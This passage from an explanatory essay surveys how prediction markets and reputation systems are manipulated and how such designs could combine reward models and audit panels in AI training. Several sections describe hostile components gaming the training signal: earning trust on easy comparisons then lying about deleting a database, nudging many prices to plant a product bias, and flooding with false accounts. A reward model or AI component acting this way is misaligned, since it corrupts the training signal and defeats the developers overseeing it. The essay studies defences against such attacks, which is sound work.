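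A follow-up used 110 Manifold markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. This time Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices recovered somewhat faster, but they were still higher in the yes group than in the no group on each of the six days with complete data. Among markets with recent trading, the correction was 43%, similar to the 51% in the play-money experiment. Real money did not prevent manipulation, though the sample is too small for a precise comparison.

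The Iowa and Manifold results do not necessarily conflict. The Iowa traders were watching one national election, while an average Manifold market had 27 traders and little activity. A 5-point push may also look too ordinary to attract attention. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that very large pushes would have less lasting effects because other traders would not find the new price credible.

### Traders with millions to spend

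In 2012 people bet more than $230 million on the US presidential election through the website Intrade. *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) studied every trade by its 6,300 accounts. One trader lost almost $6.9 million betting on Mitt Romney. This trader supplied about a quarter of all the money bet on Romney, and a third in the last two weeks.

On Election Day the trader placed large standing orders to buy Romney contracts at about 30 cents on the dollar and sell Barack Obama contracts at about 70 cents, so nobody could push Obama's price above 70 cents without buying everything on offer at that price. Obama's price on Betfair, a larger betting exchange, moved as results came in, but on Intrade it stayed almost still for hours. The trader spent more than $375,000 to hold it there between 7:30 and 9 p.m. When the trader then paused, Obama's price on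 Intrade quickly rose to match Betfair's.

Thousands of people traded on Intrade, and they could see a better estimate on Betfair. But filling all the trader's orders at 7:30 p.m. would have taken more than $100,000. Nobody could transfer new money to Intrade quickly, so those who knew the price was wrong did not have enough money on the site to correct it.

Rothschild and Sethi consider several motives. The trader may have believed that Romney would win, but Romney contracts were cheaper on Betfair, though Betfair was harder for Americans to use. The bets could also have been a hedge against stock market losses, but share prices did not respond to the election in a way that would have made the hedge effective. Rothschild and Sethi think it more plausible that the trader wanted to make Romney look competitive, which might have helped with fundraising, morale and turnout. A loss of $7 million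 is small compared with the $2.6 billion spent on the presidential campaign.

Sethi explains that a group of traders on Polymarket had a clearer financial motive in September 2024. The site had a side market on whether Kamala Harris would have the highest price in its main election market for most of a particular three-hour period. The group bet heavily on Harris in the main market, with one trader betting about $2.5 million. One trader also bought about 140,000 contracts in the side market for $11,000 and would have gained about $130,000 if the plan had worked.

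The attempt failed, but the group lost only a few thousand dollars because it could resell most of its Harris contracts. With an LMSR market maker, a trader who reverses its own purchase before anyone else trades gets all its money back. If a training program read the price while trading was still open, a component could push the price just before the reading and reverse the trade afterwards at no cost.

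### Attacks and disputes over settlement

The traders in five-minute Bitcoin contracts, described earlier, tried to change the result that settled their bets rather than the market's forecast. Dai and colleagues show that the traders did this mainly when a small push could change the result. The two sides had nearly equal prices just before the close in about 6% of periods, and the increase in late orders for Bitcoin was 3.9 times as large in these periods as in the others. When a suspicious late push favored the side that was slightly behind, that side won 65% of the time, compared with 41% in normal periods.

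The settlement price came from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges and takes medians to limit the effect of unusual figures. This gave less protection than it might seem to, because traders who profit from price differences keep prices on the exchanges close together, so a push on a large exchange can spread to the others. A panel of auditors could have the same weakness, since taking the median of their verdicts guards against one corrupt auditor but not against false information that all of them rely on.

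Fifteen-minute contracts were much harder to attack than five-minute ones. Late orders rose by only about 7%, compared with 50%, and Dai and colleagues found no effect on the Bitcoin price. In their model, a push matters only if Bitcoin is still close to its starting price near the end, and a longer contract gives the price more time to move away. Similarly, one auditor matters most when the rest of the panel is evenly split.

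Settlement can also fail without an attack. After the disputed US presidential election of 1876, each party accused the other of fraud. John Morrissey, who ran the leading betting pools in New York, cancelled the bets and returned the money minus his commission. Rhode and Strumpf report that this angered many bettors and contributed to a state ban on such pools. Organisers later specified that bets on contested elections would pay out on whoever took office. A developer would similarly need a rule for when the panel cannot agree or later withdraws its verdict.

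Traders may also misunderstand the rule for paying out a contract. The Iowa winner contract in 2000 paid out on the popular vote, which Al Gore won. When television networks announced that Bush had won the Electoral College, the price of Bush's contract still rose to almost a dollar, and traders did not correct it until the next day. A reward model trained to predict what users like could make a similar mistake if the panel judged accuracy instead.

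### What would protect a training run?

A market of three or ten reward models would be even smaller than the average market on Manifold. Each comparison would have its own price and only a few bets, so having many comparisons would not bring more bets against an attempt to move any one price.

Prices recovered within minutes on TradeSports and within hours in Iowa because traders noticed the change and responded. Extra time would similarly help AI overseers that can look for more evidence, but not fixed reward models.

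An outside estimate would be easier to provide. The developer could keep one or more reward models out of the market and compare their scores with the price, much as people compared Intrade with Betfair. The developer would have to act on any large difference, for example by auditing the comparison. Comparing scores would not reveal errors that the outside models share with the market.

A training run also settles bets repeatedly, while an election market settles them only once. The Intrade trader could keep betting on Romney until the election because no earlier settlement took the trader's money. A component that made similar bets in the proposed market would start losing influence after the first unfavourable audit.

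A careful manipulator might therefore avoid large bets and shift many prices slightly, as Rasooly and Rozzi did. It could add 5 points to an answer's price whenever the answer recommends a particular company's products. No single price would look suspicious, but the chatbot could learn the preference from thousands of comparisons. The developer could detect this by running the market with and without each component and comparing the average prices for different kinds of answer.

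## Can the damage from hostile components be limited?

The Kelly bound limits the damage a component can do by nudging thousands of prices, each by too little to notice. The market's total loss can exceed that of an honest member with starting share w by at most ln(1/w) nats, even if all the other members work together. But much of that excess can fall on a single comparison, and a patient attacker can choose which one.

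### Earning trust and then using it

Suppose a hostile member, H, holds 99% of the money and an honest member holds 1%. On the next comparison, the honest member gives A a probability of 0.99 and H gives it 0.01. The price is

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.02.

If A wins the audit, the honest member's share rises to 0.5. If H tells the same lie again, the price is 0.5, and another verdict for A raises the honest share to 0.99. The market loses 3.91 nats more than the honest member on the first comparison, 0.68 on the second and 0.01 on the third. The total extra loss never exceeds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, however long H keeps lying.

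H also has to earn its 99% first, which takes 49 audited comparisons if the two members start with equal money and H gives every verdict 0.99 while the honest member gives it 0.9. Over those comparisons, the market does about 4 nats better than the honest member would have alone. Counting from the start, H can therefore make the market at most ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, worse than the honest member.

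That looks harmless only because log loss counts every comparison equally. H could build its record on 49 easy questions about style, then lie once about whether an AI agent may safely delete a company's database. The audit would take half of the market's money from H, but the database would already be gone.

Keeping a separate account of each member's wealth for each topic would help, because H would have to be accurate about dangerous actions before it had much influence over them. It could still exploit that influence later. For an irreversible action, the developer needs the audit before acting and can use the price only to decide which proposals the panel reviews first.

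### Capping one member's influence

The developer can also cap the weight of any one member in the price and spread the excess over the other members in proportion to their wealth. Suppose that several honest members hold the remaining 1% of the wealth in the example above, and that each gives A a probability of 0.99. The second column of the table shows the price of A when H lies. The third shows the harm the cap does if the rich member is instead the best one, giving every verdict a probability of 0.99 while the others give it 0.5.

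| Cap on one member's weight | Price of A when the rich member lies | Extra loss over 1,000 comparisons when the rich member is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | almost none |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 51 nats |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 284 nats |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 425 nats |

Capping each member's weight at c limits the damage that one hostile member can do on any comparison to ln(1/(1 − c)) nats, relative to the others' combined forecast. But the capped market can fall behind its best member by up to ln(1/c) nats on every comparison, so its total regret no longer has a fixed limit. With N members and a cap of 1/N, the market is a plain average of the members' forecasts.

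A developer could train on the uncapped price for ordinary comparisons and use a capped price where one mistake would be serious. The cap has to apply to each owner rather than each member, because an owner with three members, each capped at 0.3, could control 90% of the price.

### A thousand false accounts

False identities cause a similar problem before any member has a track record. Suppose an attacker enters a thousand hostile copies, each with the same starting wealth as the one honest member. The honest member then holds 1/1,001 of the wealth, and the limit on the market's excess loss rises to ln 1,001, or 6.9 nats. A million copies would raise it only to 13.8 nats.

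If the honest member gives A a probability of 0.99 and every copy gives it 0.01, the price of A is 0.011. It rises to 0.098 after one verdict for A and to 0.90 after two, so the market recovers after very few audits. But if the panel audits 2% of comparisons, two audits take 100 comparisons on average, and a chatbot could learn a lot from 100 false prices.

Attackers who can rejoin under new names are more dangerous. Suppose the developer gives each newcomer 10% of the money, the honest members give A a probability of 0.99, and an attacker gives it 0.01. The attacker lowers the price of A from 0.99 to 0.89, loses nearly all its money when A wins, and returns under a new name. Each repetition adds about 0.10 nats to the market's loss, which comes to 104 nats over 1,000 audited comparisons. The loss keeps growing because each new account dilutes the honest members' share again.

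A developer that picks ten reward models for its own training run can mostly prevent a supplier from gaining extra influence by entering several models. It can give starting wealth to suppliers instead of models, so that a supplier with five models has to divide one share among them. This also reduces the influence of related models that make the same mistakes, even when nobody intended harm. Open labelling platforms are harder to protect, because one person may hold many accounts without the platform knowing.

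### Charging for entry

If traders must fund their own bets, extra accounts give them no free money. *Reputation Markets* (Yan and Van Roy, 2008) analyses a market of this kind for rating online content. Traders buy contracts whose payoff depends on the advertising revenue the content later earns. They can pay c to learn about the content's quality or rely on the price. A manipulator wants the content's reputation to be too high or too low, and the other traders don't know which.

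In equilibrium, the typical error of someone who relies on the price is e^(ac) times that of someone who paid for the information, where a measures the traders' dislike of risk and c is the cost of the information. If ac is 0.1, the error is 10.5% larger. The traders' uncertainty about the manipulator's aim does not change this ratio, because more uncertainty makes information more profitable, and more traders buy it until the error returns to the same level. This conclusion is more modest than Hanson and Oprea's, in whose model manipulation can make the price more accurate.

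Extra accounts don't help the manipulator because only the total amount it buys affects the price. If the price tracks observable quality closely enough (a correlation above 0.71), the manipulator loses money on its trades on average, though it may gain more from the false reputation than it loses.

Like Hanson and Oprea's model, this one assumes unlimited budgets and traders who can buy better information, so it does not describe fixed reward models. Giving every account free money favours attackers with many accounts, and selling influence favours rich attackers. A developer can avoid both problems by giving newcomers very little influence and making them earn the rest.

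### The influence limiter

Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami designed such a system for recommender systems, which predict what a person will like from other people's ratings. Sellers have an obvious reason to cheat these systems, and on the news site Digg a side market grew up in which people could pay for votes. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe an algorithm that limits the total damage from a given number of false accounts. In a market of judges, it would work like this:

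1. The system starts with a prediction for a comparison and takes the judges' reports in a fixed order.
2. It moves the prediction only part of the way that each report would suggest. The judge's reputation determines how far.
3. After the audit, it measures how much each judge's move reduced or increased the error, compared with the prediction just before that move.
4. It adds any improvement to the judge's reputation and subtracts any harm.

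Each move must be small enough that the harm a judge can do never exceeds its reputation. For squared error, which runs from 0 to 1, moving the prediction a fraction β of the way towards a judge's report can raise the error by at most β. A judge with a reputation of R can therefore move the prediction a fraction R of the way towards its report, or all the way if R is 1 or more.

Suppose the developer wants to keep the damage from 1,000 false accounts below one unit, which is the error of one prediction that is certain and wrong. Every account starts with a reputation of 0.001. An honest judge sees that the current predicted probability of A winning is 0.5 and reports 0.9, so the system moves the prediction to 0.5004. If A wins, the squared error has fallen by 0.0004, and the judge's reputation rises to 0.0014. If this keeps happening, its reputation grows by about 40% each time at first and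 passes 1 after 22 comparisons, at which point its reports count in full.

A hostile account can lose only the 0.001 it started with, plus whatever it has earned by improving predictions. If each account starts with c/n, an attacker with up to n accounts can cause at most c of immediate damage in total. Resnick and Sami prove this under mild conditions on the attacker's strategy. The limit does not depend on how many raters are honest. A rater who wants to maximize their influence does best by rating honestly.

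An attacker might use one account to spoil a prediction and another to earn reputation by repairing it. In the simple version above, the second account gains at most what the first one loses, so the attacker gains no reputation overall.

Even with the limiter, a trusted member can betray that trust. A judge with a reputation of 1 can turn a nearly perfect prediction into a completely wrong one, using up its whole reputation in one comparison. Resnick and Sami deliberately accept this, limiting net damage rather than the damage on each item so that good raters can gain influence over time.

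They also do not rule out attacks in which a rater misleads later raters, because the algorithm penalizes a rater only for the immediate change in the prediction. This matters mainly for AI overseers that read earlier reports.

### What resistance to false accounts costs

In the example, the system ignores most of what an honest judge reports for about 20 comparisons, while the judge builds its reputation. To resist a million accounts instead of a thousand, the developer would start each one with a reputation of 0.000001, and an honest judge would need about 21 more comparisons to gain full influence. The information the system discards from each honest rater grows in proportion to log(n/c).

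Resnick and Sami proved that any system that limits the damage from n false accounts to c must, in the worst case, discard information of order log(n/c) from each genuine rater. Their proof uses attackers who guess at random. It takes many ratings to tell a good judge from a lucky guesser, and it takes more as the number of guessers grows, because the luckiest of them will tend to have a better record.

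If 1,000 accounts guess the results of ten audits by tossing coins, about one will get all ten right. With a million accounts, about one will get 20 right. A developer who trusts any account with ten correct answers in a row is therefore safe from a handful of guessers but not from a thousand.

A system that could withstand an unlimited number of false accounts would therefore have to ignore the honest ones completely, which would make it useless. The developer has to limit n by checking identities, charging for accounts or choosing the members itself.

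### Letting honest users find one another

The influence limiter relies on a trusted verdict. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) instead relies on honest users to notice, on average, whether other users treat them well. In the main example, two users, Alice and Bob, meet at random, and Alice can give up 1 unit of value to do Bob a favour worth slightly more than 1 unit to him on average. Some favours turn out to be worthless, so an outsider who hears that Bob got nothing can't tell whether Alice had bad luck, Alice only pretended to help, or Bob is lying.

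The full model has N users and T rounds. In each round two users meet, and they interact only if both agree. Each then receives a payoff between −ρ and ρ, and sees only their own. Christiano compares the honest users' total payoff with what they would have earned by always dealing with each other and never with anyone else. The protocol guarantees that they fall short of this by at most an amount of order

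ρ(NT²)^(1/3).

The guarantee holds simultaneously for every group of users who follow the protocol, without anyone knowing in advance who belongs to which group. It holds even if a large majority of users are dishonest and collude. Groups with incompatible tastes can each get nearly the result they would have had on their own.

In the protocol, a central program keeps a probability of interaction for every pair of users, starting at 1. After each interaction, a learning algorithm looks for adjustments that would have increased the total payoff, such as raising the probabilities within a group or lowering those between the group and outsiders. If an honest group were doing much worse than it could on its own, joining its members together and cutting them off from everyone else would have brought a large improvement. The algorithm guarantees that no available adjustment would have helped much,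 so no honest group can be doing much worse than it could on its own.

Let k be the number of rounds per user, T/N. The guarantee limits the loss to order ρk^(2/3) for each user in the system, honest or not. Christiano also proves that no protocol can get below the order of ρ√(NT) in total, or ρ√k per user. If we ignore constant factors, 1,000 rounds per user give a limit of 100ρ per user, compared with a theoretical minimum of about 32ρ.

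The honest users bear the whole loss. If they make up 10% of the community, the limit on the loss is 1,000ρ each, but they could gain at most about 200ρ each from dealing with each other in that time. The guarantee is therefore uninformative until there are many more rounds. Christiano estimates that better bounds could reduce the interactions each user needs from tens of thousands to hundreds in plausible cases.

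### Why the protocol uses the logarithm of wealth

In the favour example, one user helps and another benefits, so the program has to keep track of who owes what. It gives each user some wealth and moves a little from Bob to Alice when she helps him. If the payment for each favour were fixed, Bob could run out of wealth, and honest users would have to stop helping each other. Manipulators could cause this on purpose by hoarding wealth.

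Christiano instead sets the transfer so that both users get the same total when each user's payoff is added to a multiple of the change in the logarithm of its wealth. The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a poor user gives up only a small amount and never runs out. The program learns from a shared payoff, which is the average of the two users' payoffs, weighted by wealth.

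Suppose a favour gives Alice a payoff of −1 and Bob 1.5. The program records the average payoff, weighted by wealth. If they have equal wealth, this is 0.25, and the program treats the favour as worthwhile. If Bob has only a tenth as much wealth as Alice because he has taken many favours and returned few, it is (−1 + 0.15)/1.1 = −0.77. The program then learns to stop such favours, without ever formally banning Bob.

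As in the Kelly market, total wealth is fixed and no member's wealth goes below zero, which limits how much a dishonest member can take from the others.

### What the reputation system cannot do

Christiano says that the protocol assumes the system can verify identities, and that its limit on the damage from each dishonest user is too loose to discourage an attacker from creating thousands of them. He suggests that new users could pay a deposit large enough to cover any harm they might do, and get it back if the interaction went well. This seems workable for a small purchase, but not for a judge whose one false report could approve a dangerous action, because no deposit would cover the harm.

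Honest users also gain by reporting slightly lower payoffs than they received. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem from economics implies that no protocol can in general both give this guarantee and make honesty an equilibrium. The protocol handles one interaction at a time. If k pairs interact at once, the loss can grow in proportion to k, which is a problem for training runs that process comparisons in large batches.

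Reward models face a more basic difficulty, because a single chatbot trained on one price gives every group the same result. Christiano's method can protect every honest group at once because different users can make different decisions.

### Sharing experience of reward models

A later design is closer to the problem of choosing among reward models. In *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016), N users choose among M experts. In each round, one user picks an expert, sees how well every expert did and posts the results for others to use. Dishonest users may post anything. The experts could be reward models, and the users could be companies that each check the models on their own work.

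The honest users' total regret, compared with using the best single expert for all of them, is at most of order √(T(ln M + N)). They don't need to know which users are honest or how many there are, because the algorithm learns this as it goes.

Each expert has its own learning program, which sets how much the expert takes part in each user's decisions. The program is designed to increase the expert's weight. If a hostile user keeps reporting that a good expert did badly, the program learns to keep that expert out of the hostile user's decisions. The false reports then stop lowering the expert's weight for everyone else.

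An expert could still lose weight by advising users for whom it is right and wrong equally often, because a weight that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends up 1% lower. The full algorithm therefore has each program maximise the expected logarithm of its weight, as a Kelly bettor would, to avoid pointless swings.

The users' gain from sharing depends heavily on the fraction of them who are honest. With ten experts and a large community that is 99% honest, the bound on each honest user's regret is roughly a seventh of the bound for a user who learns alone, ignoring constant factors. If only 10% are honest, the bound is no better than the one for learning alone, because finding the honest tenth of the community is about as hard as finding the best of ten experts.

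*Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017) shows that a network of links between users, such as friendships, can tighten the bound on damage. The extra regret per user then depends on the fraction of honest users' links that lead to dishonest users, rather than on the fraction of all users who are dishonest. If 10% of users are dishonest but only 0.1% of honest users' links lead to them, the leading term of the bound is ten times smaller. For reward models, a developer might use shared owners, training data or base models as links.

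The same work shows that when there are many options and users see only the result of the one they chose, sharing information can't in the worst case protect them much better than learning alone. This is a reason for caution about systems that try only one reward model at a time. It is safer to have every reward model judge each audited comparison, as the members of a betting market do.

### When part of the training data is false

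Hostile labellers can also corrupt a component before it ever joins the market. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, studied how far false ratings distort a recommender system's predictions for an honest user. If a fraction r of the data is false and the user has already rated n products, the average distortion is at most

(1/n) ln(1/(1 − r)),

measured in nats. This holds even if the manipulators work together and know all the honest data.

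The result applies to linear algorithms, whose prediction is a mixture of the prediction they would make from the honest data alone, with initial weight 1 − r, and the one they would make from the false data, with initial weight r. As the user rates more products, the weight shifts to whichever part predicts those ratings better. The total extra log loss is at most ln(1/(1 − r)), for the same reason as when a manipulator holds a share r of the wealth in a Kelly market. Dividing this bound by n gives the bound on the average extra loss.

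For yes-or-no ratings, accuracy falls by at most the square root of half the distortion. Suppose the system would be right 80% of the time without manipulation, and 10% of the ratings are false. After 21 ratings the distortion is at most 0.105/21 = 0.005, so accuracy falls by at most 5 points, to no lower than 75%. Reaching the same 5-point limit takes 139 ratings if half are false and 461 if 90% are false.

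Nearest-neighbour algorithms, which base predictions on the users with the most similar histories, have no such protection. A user's new ratings may push honest people out of the group of neighbours and leave the manipulators in it. Yan and Van Roy added false ratings to real Netflix data. The distortion stayed below the theoretical limit for two algorithms that are exactly or approximately linear, but far exceeded it for a nearest-neighbour algorithm.

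The limit applies to the average over many products, so manipulators could still distort the prediction for one. They could rate everything as honest users do except the product they want to promote, and the user's other ratings would then give the algorithm no reason to distrust them. With half the data false, the predicted probability that the user will dislike that product could fall from 90% to 45%, although the average over 139 products would hardly change. The formula suggests what audits might achieve for reward models but doesn't guarantee it, because most reward models are neural networks, whose predictions are not simple mixtures of this kind.

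### What each design needs

The designs differ most in what the developer has to know or control.

| Design | Control over identities | Source of the verdicts | Must the developer know how many members are honest? | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly market | A fixed total of starting wealth | Audits | No, one good honest member is enough | Total excess loss |
| Kelly market with caps | Knowledge of who owns each member | Audits | Roughly, to choose the cap | Damage on each comparison |
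| Resnick and Sami's influence limiter | An upper limit on false accounts | Audits | No | Total immediate damage |
| Christiano's reputation system | Verified identities | Users' reports of their own payoffs | No | Each honest group's total shortfall |
| Christiano's shared learning | Verified identities | Users' reports on the experts | No | Each honest group's total regret |
| Yan and Van Roy's linear filtering | A limit on the false share of the data | The user's own ratings | Only to calculate the limit | Average distortion |

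A developer that chooses its own reward models already controls identities, so it has little need for the influence limiter. The developer can give each supplier a fixed starting share, let the Kelly market adjust the shares, and cap them where a single error would do serious harm. The cap has to be lower if more suppliers are hostile, because with a cap of 0.2, two hostile suppliers could control 40% of the price and three could control 60%.

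The influence limiter suits an open platform where anyone can become a labeller, if the platform can estimate how many accounts an attacker could control. Christiano's designs are the only ones in the table that would let groups of honest users protect themselves without a shared audit panel, but each group would need its own chatbot, or at least its own choice of reward model.
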